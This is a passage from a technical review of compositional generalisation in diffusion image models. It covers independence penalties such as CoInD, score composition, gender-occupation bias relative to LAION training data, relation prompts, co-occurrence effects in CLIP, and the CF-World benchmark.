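The first term on the right is ordinary training error, and the second is the mismatch between the joint distribution and the one built from separate concepts. An earlier theorem states that, under some conditions, the distance between two distributions is at most a constant times the square root of the average squared difference between their scores. For the first term this yields the usual diffusion loss. For the second, taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to *x* removes *p*(*c*) and *p*(*c*ᵢ), since they don't depend on the picture. The result is the Fisher divergence between the two distributions:

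$$L_{\text{CI}} = \mathbb{E}\left\lVert s(x,c) - s(x) - \sum_i \left[s(x,c_i)-s(x)\right]\right\rVert^2$$

To save computation, each training step picks two concepts at random and penalises only

$$\left\lVert s(x,c_i,c_j) - s(x,c_i) - s(x,c_j) + s(x)\right\rVert^2$$

Gaudi and colleagues then drop the square roots, because they made training less stable, and minimise the usual loss plus λ times the penalty. The penalty is zero when adding "blue" shifts the model's prediction by the same amount whether or not the condition also names a digit.

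One example uses four clusters of points centred on the corners of a square, (±1, ±1). The training data omits the cluster at (1, 1). An ordinary model that adds its separate scores puts the missing cluster between the two neighbouring corners. Under the constraint, the other three centres determine the missing cluster's centre: (1, −1) + (−1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (1, 1).

### How much the penalty helps

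Besides the gains in the table, the penalty reduced something very like a spurious association between digit and colour. Gaudi and colleagues trained on the unequal set, then asked for a 4 without naming a colour. The penalty raised the variety of colours from 1.71 to 2.63 bits; ten equally common colours would give 3.32. On rendered 3D objects with six attributes, accuracy on missing combinations rose from 51.56% to 91.10% with added scores.

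Results varied widely between pairs, which the averages don't show. When training included 19 of the 100 digit-colour pairs, some of the missing pairs came out right more than 90% of the time and others almost never.

The evidence is weaker for faces. Gaudi and colleagues trained on celebrity photographs without any smiling men and then asked for smiling men. With both labels in one condition, CoInD raised the success rate from 2.51% to 8.63%. When the scores were added instead, CoInD reached 8.79%, below the ordinary model's 10.55% and the 24.20% from separate models for each attribute. The paper still presents CoInD as better across these tasks, and CoInD's pictures did resemble real photographs of smiling men more closely.

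They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older text-to-image model, on the same faces. Combining two separate prompts worked 49.15% of the time with the penalty and 14.19% without it. For the single prompt "photo of a smiling male celebrity", which is how most people would write it, the figures were 58.57% and 56.57%. On this model, then, the penalty mainly helped with combining separate prompts, which few users need to do. Gaudi (2025), in *Compositionality in Diffusion Models*, reports that the method's synthetic pictures also improve classifiers' accuracy on the group they classify worst when the mix of attribute combinations changes.

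### When independence is the wrong assumption

A model can satisfy the penalty without learning any concepts. Gaudi and colleagues found that if λ is too large, the model ignores its conditions and samples from the overall distribution, where all the differences between scores are zero. A low divergence therefore has to be read together with the accuracy.

A more basic difficulty is the assumption that attributes vary independently, which fails when one influences another, as when a stroke's thickness affects its brightness. A clean picture of a stroke shows both properties clearly, so they are independent given the picture, even if they are strongly correlated in the world. The assumption has more effect at the noisy steps, where both properties are uncertain and one helps predict the other. The penalty discourages the model from making this prediction, even though it is legitimate because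 thickness really does influence brightness.

How much harm this does depends on the prompt. Someone who asks for a thick but faint stroke wants to break the usual link between thickness and brightness, but a prompt that mentions only thickness should produce the brightness that normally follows from it. The same applies to "a fish on a desk" and "a fish". The penalty affects both kinds of prompt because it constrains the single-concept scores, which the model also uses when a prompt leaves the other concept open. A developer would have to use knowledge of the world to choose which pairs of concepts to penalise. CoInD also needs a fixed list of attributes and a label for each one on every training picture.

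### When separate contributions add up

Even perfect scores don't always add up correctly, because, as with guidance, combining noisy distributions isn't the same as adding noise to the combined one. *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that the addition works under a condition called factorized conditionals. Each concept *i* must affect only its own region *M*ᵢ of the picture, leave everything else distributed as in the background *b*, and be independent of the other regions. The combined distribution then simplifies to

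$$p_b(x)\prod_i \frac{p_i(x)}{p_b(x)} = p_b(x_{M_b}) \prod_i p_i(x_{M_i})$$

where *M*<sub>b</sub> is the part of the picture that no concept affects. Each region comes from its own concept. Since diffusion adds noise to every pixel independently, the regions stay independent at every noise level, and adding the scores produces the right samples.

Few concepts occupy separate pixels, but the condition may hold in a model's internal features. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, proves that a related kind of composition is equivalent to a local form of the score, in which each part of the prediction depends on only a few pixels and a few conditions. On CLEVR, a dataset of simple 3D objects, models that could handle more objects than they saw in training had local scores, and models that failed didn't. Enforcing locality in a failing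 model made it succeed, which is better evidence that locality causes the success than the correlation alone. In SDXL, a large text-to-image model, Bradley found little evidence in pixel space that different parts of the picture depend on different conditions, but found evidence of this in the learned features. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) offers related evidence that diffusion models assemble pictures from features at several levels.

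Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*. They distinguish the error caused by adding noisy scores, which better sampling can reduce, from the error in the scores themselves. A combination that is rare in training lies where the model has had little training data, so its scores there are poor. In a two-dimensional example, one condition stretched a cloud of points horizontally and another vertically, and the task was to stretch it both ways. The example satisfies the factorization condition, so a correction that runs many candidate samples and keeps the better-weighted ones should have made no difference. With exact scores it made none, and the distance from the target stayed at about 0.11. With scores learned from 10,000 samples, the distance grew from 0.39 without the correction to 2.82 with 256 candidates, because the correction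 amplified the model's errors.

The paper repeats the comparison with generated pictures of rooms. A couch and a painting mostly occupy different parts of a room, while a couch and a coffee table both take up floor space. When rooms with both objects were common in training, the correction produced pictures containing both. When such rooms made up less than 2% of the training pictures, a couch and a painting still appeared together occasionally, but a couch and a coffee table never did in the samples shown, and the pictures were badly warped. The paper shows example pictures for this part but gives no counts.

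Soiffer and colleagues conjecture that no sampling method can efficiently fix such cases for standard diffusion models. They suggest changing the model or its training, for example with object-centric or causal designs. Their negative result concerns combining separate conditions after training, so it doesn't contradict the successes of Okawa and Park and their colleagues, whose models received all the labels together.

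The two groups that added scores disagree on whether separate models combine better than a single shared one. Soiffer and colleagues found that separate models had larger errors, and they suggest that sharing weights helps composition. In the CoInD experiments, separate models combined concepts better than the ordinary shared model whenever some combinations were missing. The results may differ because Soiffer and colleagues gave each separate model only the pictures for one condition, whereas each separate model in the CoInD comparison learned all the values of an attribute.

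### What explicit concept variables have to beat

Ordinary diffusion models separate concepts well on some of these datasets and badly on others. On the rendered 3D objects, a standard model that received all six labels at once drew 95.88% of the missing combinations correctly, and the CoInD penalty raised this to 99.57%. On the coloured digits, the standard model drew 33% correctly. Whether an architecture with explicit concept variables looks necessary could therefore depend on which dataset and missing combinations its developers test.

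Labels with one digit for shape and another for colour already separate the two concepts, which is part of what a concept bottleneck does. A concept bottleneck is a layer that forces information through labelled concept variables. Okawa and colleagues acknowledge that a text encoder may fail to separate concepts in this way. If a developer adds labelled variables to a text-to-image model and it improves, the improvement may therefore come from the labels rather than the architecture. To measure the architecture's contribution, the developer could compare the model with an ordinary one that receives the same labels as extra input and trains on the same pictures, for long enough that any late improvement would appear.

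Plain prompts alone don't fully test the ordinary model, since Park and colleagues could get the missing combinations out of networks that appeared to have failed. If directly changing the ordinary model's internal encoding lets it match the model with explicit variables, then those variables improved control by making an existing ability easier to use. Their benefit would not be evidence that the ordinary model had confused the concepts.

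## How closely do generated images follow the training data?

In the small-scale experiments, researchers chose which combinations to leave out of training. With a model trained on web data, they can usually only count what the data contains and check whether the counts predict the model's behaviour. Most use the public LAION datasets, because Stable Diffusion and several open versions of CLIP were trained on them.

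### Gender and occupation

For a prompt like "a photo of an engineer", researchers can compare the model's pictures with the engineers in its training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, did this for 62 occupations and Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each occupation they sampled 500 LAION pairs whose caption named it, and generated 500 pictures for each of four prompts. They used CLIP to classify the gender of the person shown. If *G* is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and *T* the percentage in the training pictures, the amplification is

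$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

A positive value means that the generated pictures are further from an even split between women and men than the training pictures are. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures, which is 25 percentage points from an even split, and 10% of those in the generated pictures, which is 40 points from it. The value for engineers is therefore 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points.

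Seshadri and colleagues trace most of this increase to a mismatch between captions and prompts, though guidance could also produce such an increase. The prompts never stated a gender, while 59.5% of the training captions did. As with the yellow strawberries, caption writers tended to mention what was unusual. For mechanics, the captions stated the gender of 68% of the women and 30% of the men.

Suppose that 20% of the mechanics in the training pictures are women. Captions that leave gender out then cover 32% of the women and 70% of the men, so the share of women among these captions is

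$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.32}{0.2 \times 0.32 + 0.8 \times 0.70} \approx 10\%$$

A model that perfectly reproduced the gender ratio in pictures with such captions would draw 10% women and seem to amplify the skew by ten points. The real figures for engineers fit this explanation, since women made up 10% of both the generated pictures and the training pictures whose captions left gender out.

Another mismatch is that many captions with the word "president" are about the president of a company or a club, while Stable Diffusion drew heads of state. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also repeated the comparison using the 500 captions most similar to each prompt. Finally, they used the training captions as prompts.

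| Comparison | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't state a gender | 8.66 |
| Only captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |
| The same, only captions that don't state a gender | 2.05 |

The 0.68 average is weak evidence of low amplification, because the model follows a caption's stated gender 98% of the time, which leaves those captions little room to show any. The 2.05 average is more informative and still small. The averages also exclude occupations whose skew changed direction between training and generation, and an increase in one occupation can cancel a decrease in another.

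Some amplification remains unexplained, and its size depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. With both restrictions in place, amplification was 1.11 points for prompts beginning "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 points for those beginning "A portrait photo of". Women made up 9.4% of the attorneys in the portrait photos but 65.1% of those "at work", so a result from a single prompt is weak evidence of how a model depicts an occupation.

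The disagreement over amplification is partly about definitions. The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) defines amplification as any shift away from the proportions in the training data, and uses the same pair of figures for engineers as its example. By that definition the model does amplify the skew, but the cause may be what captions omit, and changing the image generator would not fix that. The matched comparison does not solve the problem for users either, since *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (2023) found a large gap between real prompts and LAION's text.

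Comparisons with labour statistics, like the one by Abdel Magid and colleagues, can't settle this dispute, because they don't include the training data. Abdel Magid and colleagues also report that nearly all pictures generated for "a person with a disability" contained a wheelchair. Without a count of the training pictures, nobody can tell whether the model exaggerated that association or copied it.

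In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender of almost 200 million people in LAION-400M, a set of 400 million image-text pairs. For each of thousands of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they compared the share of women in the training pictures with the share in generated ones. A linear fit accounted for 64% of the variance between words in Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 63% in version 1.4. For CLIP, the figure was between 57% and 71%, depending on the test pictures.

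Girrbach and colleagues describe this as predicting 60–70% of the models' gender bias. More exactly, the training data predicts which words lean towards men or women, and by how much relative to other words. If a model doubled every skew in the data, its skews would still fit a straight line perfectly, so the result doesn't show whether the models amplify the data's skews. The counts also only approximate Stable Diffusion's training data, which consisted of subsets of a larger LAION dataset.

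### Why a horse doesn't ride an astronaut

The training data can predict whether a model correctly draws a specific relation named in a prompt. Stable Diffusion can draw an astronaut riding a horse, but when asked for a horse riding an astronaut, it tends to draw the astronaut riding the horse again. A common explanation is that the familiar arrangement keeps the model from producing the unfamiliar one.

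Lovering and Pavlick (2023), in *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*, tested this on Stable Diffusion 2.1. They used a parser to extract subject–verb–object triples from about 134 million LAION captions and turned 769 triples into prompts, many of them in both orders. They generated one picture per prompt, and five people rated how well it matched the prompt, on a scale converted to 0–1 for analysis. They then regressed the ratings on several counts at once. The table gives the change in rating for each tenfold increase in a count, with asterisks marking effects with p < 0.05.

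| Count in the captions | Reverse order never appears | Prompt's order never appears | Both appear, prompt in the commoner order | Both appear, prompt in the rarer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt's own triple | +0.31* | – | +0.25* | +0.14* |
| The reverse triple | – | −0.06 | −0.40* | −0.11 |
| The prompt's subject, as an object elsewhere | −0.23* | −0.19* | −0.18* | +0.04 |
| The prompt's object, as a subject elsewhere | −0.18* | +0.10* | −0.13* | −0.06* |

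The first row supports the idea that models draw familiar relations better. Eighteen of 26 pictures succeeded when the prompt's triple occurred more than 100 times and the reverse order never appeared.

The second row doesn't support the usual explanation for the horse example. If no caption describes a horse riding an astronaut, the second column of figures applies. There, the frequency of the reverse triple had no detectable effect, but ratings fell when the subject usually appears as an object, as a horse does with "ride". If a few captions do describe a horse riding an astronaut, the last column applies, and neither factor had a significant effect.

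The frequency of the reverse triple did matter for prompts in the more common order. The more often captions described a ball chasing a dog, the worse the model drew a dog chasing a ball. The paper's abstract uses the astronaut and the horse to illustrate this interference, but its discussion says the evidence for that case isn't strong.

The test could have missed a modest effect, though. It used only one picture per prompt, and unfamiliar prompts already scored poorly, which left little room for a further drop. The parser also made many mistakes. In a hand check of 100 captions from which it had extracted a triple, 36 should not have yielded one.

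Larger datasets may not help much if they contain the same combinations. Chang, Zhang and colleagues suggest in *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation* that coverage of relations hasn't grown in proportion to dataset size, and they propose ways to measure the imbalance.

Further training on relations seems to help more. In a later note on his study with Pavlick, Lovering writes that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for pictures that match the prompt, has apparently improved results, though he expects the underlying problem to persist in less obvious forms. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) reports a score of 0.94 on 100 relation prompts after such training. None of the 100 was in the training set, but 62% of the distinct training prompts also described relations.

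### Captions that name what isn't there

Models also leave out things that the prompt names. *The Association Between Training Data and Text-to-Image Generation Capabilities*, a 2024 NeurIPS workshop paper, examines mismatches between training pictures and their captions as a possible cause. It proposes the training appearance ratio, which is the number of training pictures that show certain entities divided by the number of captions that mention them. If 1,000 captions mention a kettle and a toaster but only 400 pictures show both, the ratio is 0.4. Prompts for entities with higher ratios succeeded more often, and success correlated more strongly with this ratio than with earlier measures based on frequency.

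A low ratio probably means that many captions mention things the picture doesn't show. A model trained on such captions learns that it can leave out part of a prompt. But a high ratio can result from the omissions described earlier, since most fish pictures show water and few captions mention it. We could then correctly predict from the ratio that the model can draw fish and water together, but not whether it can draw a fish without water.

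In *Precision or Recall?*, Cheng, Patel and Yang (2024) trained image generators on captions that differed in precision and recall. A caption has high precision if what it mentions is in the picture, and high recall if it mentions most of what is there. Both helped the models follow prompts, but precision mattered more. This fits the idea that naming absent things does more damage than leaving out visible ones, at least when the measure is how well pictures match ordinary prompts.

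### Rare pairs or rare concepts?

A model might fail to draw a tench on a desk because its training data contains few images of fish on desks, or because it has barely learned what a tench looks like. The first problem calls for images that combine objects and settings in new ways, and the second for more pictures of tench in any setting.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, argue that how well a model handles a single concept depends on how often that concept appears in the training data. They counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five datasets and compared the counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 text-to-image models. Performance rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the count, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples improved performance about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. For the image generators, the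 main plots show an automatic aesthetic score, which rates how attractive a picture is, not whether its content is correct. The paper reports similar trends for measures of how well pictures match their prompts.

To separate the two explanations, Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words appear together than they would by chance:

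$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

In an invented set of one million captions, "fish" appears in 10,000, "water" in 50,000 and "desk" in 20,000. "Fish" and "water" would share 500 captions by chance. If they actually share 5,000, their PMI is log 10, or about 2.3 with natural logarithms. "Fish" and "desk" would share 200 by chance, so if they share only two, their PMI is log 0.01, or about −4.6. If "tench" and "angler" appear in 100 captions each, they would share 0.01 captions by chance. If they actually share 10, the pair is still rare, but it appears 1,000 times as often as chance predicts, which gives a PMI of about 6.9.

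Qu and Xie calculated PMI from the captions of LAION-400M and tested a CLIP model trained on that dataset. They used FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model, to generate 200,000 pictures, each showing an object that CLIP had to recognise alongside something else. CLIP's accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of pictures whose pairs had the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97. That correlation must be between averages over many pictures, because each answer is either right or wrong, so the 14-point gap is a better guide to the size of the effect. Larger CLIP models narrowed the gap only slightly, from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

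FLUX might draw unfamiliar pairs badly, which would make CLIP look worse than it is. Qu and Xie judged the pictures realistic even for such pairs, but they list this possibility as a limitation. In a second experiment, which largely avoids the problem, they pasted a small picture of another object into real photographs, so that the main object stayed the same while its companion changed. The gap was still 10 points, with a correlation of 0.75.

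The pattern also appeared in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures using CLIP's image encoder. With a CLIP encoder trained on LAION-400M, the gap was 15 points both on questions about text in pictures and on general open-ended questions, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.62 respectively. Qu and Xie found similar correlations with OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on a different, private dataset. They conclude that web datasets have similar distributions of pairs. Alternatively, questions about unusual combinations may be harder for any model, whatever its training data.

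It is less clear whether the effect extends to image generators. LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder, while the generators that rely on CLIP mostly use its text encoder, which Qu and Xie didn't test separately.

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, seem to contradict Qu and Xie. They tested CLIP on pairs of objects that never occurred together in its training data and could predict its performance accurately from how often each object occurred separately. They conclude that CLIP does learn to separate and recombine objects.

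The two results are compatible. All the pairs that Wiedemer and colleagues tested had a co-occurrence of zero, so differences in co-occurrence couldn't explain why CLIP did better on some than on others. PMI is a poor guide to such pairs. Once the counts are smoothed to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, PMI is lowest for pairs of the most common words, because those are the words most expected to share captions by chance. PMI would therefore predict the worst performance on the most common objects, the opposite of what the frequency account predicts. Frequency probably affects how well CLIP learns an object, and co-occurrence probably affects how well it recognises that object alongside things it rarely appears with.

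The regression by Lovering and Pavlick allows a rough comparison for image generators, because it includes counts of both whole subject-verb-object triples and their parts. When the reverse order never appeared, a tenfold increase in the whole triple's count raised the rating by 0.31. The same increase in how often the subject, verb or object filled its role in other triples raised it by 0.04, 0.12 and 0.07 respectively, and only the verb's effect was significant. When the triple itself was absent from the captions, these effects were larger, at 0.07, 0.13 and 0.19, and all were significant. The model seems to have relied on the whole triple when it appeared in the captions, and on its parts otherwise.

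### Do the counts cause the errors?

Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge that they assume the counts are the cause, and that the reasons some triples are common may matter more. A ball chasing a dog is rare in captions because it is rare in life. It is also hard to draw, because a ball has no legs or face to show that it is chasing anything, so an illustrator who had never seen LAION might struggle with the same prompt.

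Errors in counting add to the uncertainty. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) compares how often an artist or style appears in the training data with how well models imitate it. According to the paper, counting captions that contain "Van Gogh" gives a biased estimate of how often the artist appears. Automatic scoring can also be more accurate for some groups of concepts than for others, which could create or hide a correlation.

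Experiments that change the images or training data give better evidence than observation alone. Pasting an object into a photograph beside something it rarely appears with can reduce CLIP's accuracy, but this changes the test image, not the training data. Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training pairs most similar to the test images from a set of 200 million, then retrained a CLIP model on the rest. Concept frequency still predicted performance, so near-copies of the test images don't explain the trend. However, they didn't vary a concept's frequency while keeping everything else fixed.

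Qu and Xie also fine-tuned CLIP on photographs with pasted objects. This cut the gap on new pictures of the same kind from 10 points to 1, but barely changed the correlation on the generated pictures. CLIP may have learned to ignore pasted objects without getting better at recognising things in unusual combinations.

The most relevant experiments on image generators changed the training captions. In *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on synthetic captions of different length, quality and diversity. Detailed captions improved how well the models followed prompts but often made the pictures less attractive and less varied. Captions of random length mostly avoided these drawbacks. The paper also reports that the distribution of captions strongly influenced social bias in the generated pictures. This supports the explanation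 Seshadri and colleagues gave for the engineers, because it shows that captions can affect a skew rather than merely correlate with it.

None of these studies trained a large image generator on two versions of a web dataset that differed only in how often two concepts appeared together. Researchers have done this with coloured shapes and digits. Removing half the pictures of fish in water would also reduce the number of fish pictures, so a fair test would have to replace them with pictures of fish in other places. Such pictures are scarce on the web, and generating them with an existing model could introduce that model's associations into the new training set.

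## Do current image models still revert to familiar combinations?

Most of the counting studies used older image generators, such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. Newer generators can usually draw an unusual pair of objects, though they still do worse on these than on common pairs. They do far worse when a prompt changes a law of nature, but familiar correlations explain only part of that failure.

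### Scenes under altered laws

*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CF-World, a benchmark of 1,092 scenarios from physics, biology, chemistry, geography and sociology. Each scenario has three prompts. In one scenario, the first prompt describes a person wading in a swimming pool. The second adds that water has infinitely strong surface tension and that the person therefore walks on top of it. The third states the altered law but leaves the model to infer the result. The last two are prior-contradicting prompts, meaning they describe something the training data makes improbable. The paper calls them counterfactual, though they don't involve asking how an existing picture would have differed.

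Gemini-3-Pro, a model that handles both text and pictures, wrote the prompts, a short description of what each picture should show, and the scoring questions. Five co-authors reviewed 3,000 candidate scenarios and kept those that at least two approved. Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-VL-235B then answered the scoring questions about each picture. Scores run from 0 to 1. At least half of each score depends on whether the main subject shows the right outcome, and the rest depends on the surroundings and the image quality. Each cell below gives Gemini's score first and Qwen's second.

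| Model | Ordinary law | Altered law, result stated | Altered law, result inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro (closed) | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.76 / 0.67 | 0.67 / 0.59 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 (closed) | 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.74 / 0.66 | 0.56 / 0.50 |
| Seedream 5.0 (closed) | 0.89 / 0.91 | 0.73 / 0.63 | 0.61 / 0.51 |
| Nano Banana (closed) | 0.88 / 0.93 | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.52 / 0.55 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 / 0.81 | 0.48 / 0.42 | 0.29 / 0.26 |
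| BAGEL-CoT | 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.42 / 0.44 | 0.26 / 0.30 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.80 / 0.83 | 0.38 / 0.35 | 0.23 / 0.24 |
| Z-image | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.34 / 0.38 | 0.16 / 0.21 |
| SANA 1.5 | 0.75 / 0.82 | 0.30 / 0.35 | 0.17 / 0.23 |
| BAGEL | 0.73 / 0.80 | 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.15 / 0.16 |
| Lumina-DiMOO | 0.70 / 0.74 | 0.29 / 0.31 | 0.16 / 0.19 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.70 / 0.76 | 0.29 / 0.31 | 0.18 / 0.19 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.69 / 0.80 | 0.21 / 0.30 | 0.11 / 0.21 |
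| Show-o2 | 0.66 / 0.76 | 0.25 / 0.31 | 0.15 / 0.19 |

Every model scores lower when the law changes, and lower still when it has to infer the result. The closed models' scores drop much less than the open models' scores. All of these models were available by early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

Lei and colleagues suggest that a model's strong knowledge of the ordinary world can make it harder for the model to draw an altered one. Their example is Qwen-Image, which beats FLUX.2-dev on ordinary scenes but loses to it on scenes where a law of the world has changed, when Qwen3-VL is the judge. But with Gemini as judge, FLUX.2-dev is ahead on both. The four closed models lead on every kind of prompt with any judge.

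### What the scores mix together

A model can draw a person wading in a pool from memory, without applying a rule. The altered prompts require it both to apply a rule and to depart from the familiar picture, so a low score could come from difficulty with either.

Lei and colleagues tested rule-following separately on the ten open models, with 198 prompts about simple symbolic elements. The prompts covered 33 rules in ordinary and altered versions, such as gravity that pulls to the left. The models averaged 0.38 on the ordinary versions and 0.33 on the altered ones. Qwen-Image scored 0.40 on both, and FLUX.2-dev scored 0.53 and 0.52. If familiar correlations were the main obstacle, the models should have done well on the ordinary versions. They seem to have trouble applying a stated rule whether it is ordinary or altered, which is more a weakness in reasoning than a spurious association.

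The scoring procedure also widens the gap between strong and weak models. If a model's picture for the ordinary prompt scores below 0.5, the procedure sets its other two scores for that scenario to zero, so that a model gets no credit for a lucky success on a scene it can't draw normally. Gemini scored Qwen-Image's ordinary pictures 0.80 on average, which means up to 40% of them could have scored below 0.5. For Nano Banana Pro, the share could be at most 14%. The real shares are probably much smaller, but the published averages all include the zeros.

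The judges' instructions also changed between levels. For ordinary scenes, Lei and colleagues told both judges to reward pictures that generally met the criteria. For altered scenes, they told Qwen3-VL to look for flaws and score any ambiguity harshly, because it had been giving high marks to pictures of normal objects. Some of the drop in Qwen3-VL's scores may therefore come from stricter marking, but Gemini's scores drop by similar amounts even though its instructions for altered scenes were milder.

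Another weakness is that Gemini-3-Pro had several roles, including writing the questions and judging the pictures, especially as Nano Banana Pro belongs to the same family of models. There is little sign of bias, since Qwen3-VL also ranks Nano Banana Pro first, and the two judges' rankings on stated results correlate at 0.94. Two human raters agreed fairly well with both judges, but they answered Gemini's questions, so their agreement doesn't show that the questions were good. Gemini also agreed with the raters less on pictures from FLUX.2-dev than on those from Nano Banana Pro (0.58 against 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement).

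### Rare pairs and replaced nouns

A simpler test in the same paper is closer to the example of a fish on a desk. It uses 113 pairs of concepts that rarely occur together, and Gemini-3-Pro supplied a common pair to compare with each one. The model has to show both concepts in the right relation, without applying any altered law. The ten open models scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on common pairs and between 0.80 and 0.90 on rare ones, an average drop of about 0.12. With the same judge, the same models' scores dropped by about 0.46 from ordinary scenes to altered ones with a stated result.

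The two tests use different prompts and scoring criteria, so these drops are only roughly comparable. The judge could also give half marks, so an average of 0.85 might mean that 15% of the pictures failed outright or that 30% were partly wrong. Still, every model lost some accuracy on rare pairs. Current open models do revert to familiar combinations, but much less often than the main benchmark scores suggest.

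Lei and colleagues also tested whether the association is tied to particular nouns. They reworded the prompts that state a result, keeping the altered law but replacing the names of key objects or attributes with descriptions. To invent an example, "an icicle" might become "a tapering spike of frozen water". If the word "icicle" triggers a familiar picture, avoiding the word should make that picture less likely.

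All ten models improved, but only by 0.01 to 0.09. FLUX.2-dev gained the most, going from 0.42 to 0.51. SANA 1.5 gained 0.02, which is about the standard deviation of its scores across five random seeds. A description also gives the model more detail than a noun does, which could help even without an association to avoid. Rewording the ordinary prompts in the same way would have shown how much detail alone contributes.

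The paper infers a clearer division between model types than these gains support. It concludes that diffusion models attach associations to words, while models that both interpret and generate images hold them at a deeper level that rewording doesn't affect. But Show-o2, one of the latter, gained 0.06, while the diffusion models SANA 1.5 and Qwen-Image each gained 0.02.

### Associations in the text encoder

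A correlation can cause errors even when the prompt asks for a familiar pair. Given "rusty tracks with an old train", Stable Diffusion 1.5 draws the tracks but leaves out the train. It draws both for "an old train with rusty tracks", and it can draw either object alone. *Decoding Correlation-Induced Misalignment in the Stable Diffusion Workflow for Text-to-Image Generation*, by Tong, Zhang and colleagues, traces the omission to the text encoder.

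This model uses CLIP's encoder, which computes each word's vector from that word and the words before it, weighted by self-attention. In the prompt that fails, "tracks" comes first, and its weight in the vector for "train" is 0.061, higher than the 0.055 for "train" itself. In the prompt that works, "train" comes first, and its weight in the vector for "tracks" is 0.044, well below the 0.077 for "tracks" itself. Tong and colleagues conclude that putting "tracks" first makes the vector for "train" too similar to the one for "tracks".

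The image generator then uses cross-attention to link each word to regions of the picture. It ends up linking the two words to different regions when the prompt works, but to almost the same region when the prompt fails and no train appears.

The remedy changes only how the system encodes text:

1. Someone identifies the object that goes missing, here the train.
2. The procedure finds the earlier word with the most weight in that object's vector, here "tracks".
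3. Fine-tuning adjusts the last self-attention layer of the encoder to bring that weight down towards the smallest weight of any earlier word.
4. The procedure compares the versions saved over 20 rounds of fine-tuning. It keeps the one that best combines a low weight for "tracks" with little change to the other words.
5. During sampling, guidance uses the adjusted encoder for the prompt and the original encoder for the empty prompt.

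People's average rating of how well the pictures matched the prompts rose from 1.86 to 3.60 out of 5. An automatic score based on descriptions of 1,500 pictures rose only from 75.74 to 76.35, perhaps because one missing object changes such a score only slightly. The image generator stayed the same, so the result is good evidence that the encoder contributes to the omissions.

This evidence covers only Stable Diffusion 1.5. Three newer generators still followed prompts well when Spingarn and colleagues removed this mixing of words from the embeddings, so newer models may depend less on it. But an embedding of the word "fish" on its own could still carry an association with water.

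Associations from several words can also combine. *How Bias Binds* (Li, Chang and Chen) tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 by adding clothes or accessories to prompts for people in different occupations. Adding a scarf raised the gender imbalance among assistants from below 0.6 to over 0.9 on the paper's measure, while adding a briefcase reduced it among secretaries.

Their method removes the part of a word's vector *c* that points in the same direction as the vector *s* for one gender:

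$$c^* = c - \frac{\langle c, s\rangle}{\langle s, s\rangle}\, s$$

During sampling, the method estimates which gender the picture is moving towards and adds back some of the component for the other. When the prompts included clothes and accessories, the average imbalance across occupations fell from 0.69 to 0.04. The score for how well pictures matched their prompts barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.62.

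Another experiment used the prompt "a photo of an assistant wearing a pink hat", which usually produces a woman. Removing the "woman" component from "assistant", "pink" or "hat" alone had little effect. Removing it from the whole phrase "an assistant" or the whole phrase "a pink hat" produced a man. Removing it from both phrases produced a hat with nobody wearing it. Li and colleagues attribute this to "woman" also meaning "human", so that the subtraction removes both. Other associations remained after the correction. Assistants in pink hats often stood outdoors among fields and trees, and people carrying briefcases wore suits.

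### Early denoising steps

Huberman and colleagues used attention maps to examine how each word in a prompt influences the generated image. In a prompt for a howling wolf, "howling" influences both the wolf's mouth and the moon, while "dragon" influences flames that the prompt doesn't mention. For the woman writing with a dart, both "writing" and "dart" influence the area around her hand, but "writing" does so more strongly.

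Timing matters because a diffusion model settles the layout first and the details later. For "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday", the first steps produced a night scene with a moon, and later steps couldn't undo it. Huberman and colleagues instead started with a prompt for a dog and a bird and switched to the wolf and the bat partway through. The scene stayed in daylight, and the dog and bird turned into a wolf and a bat. When they started with a rat in place of the bat, the early layout had no flying animal, and the result was a sitting wolf with bat wings.

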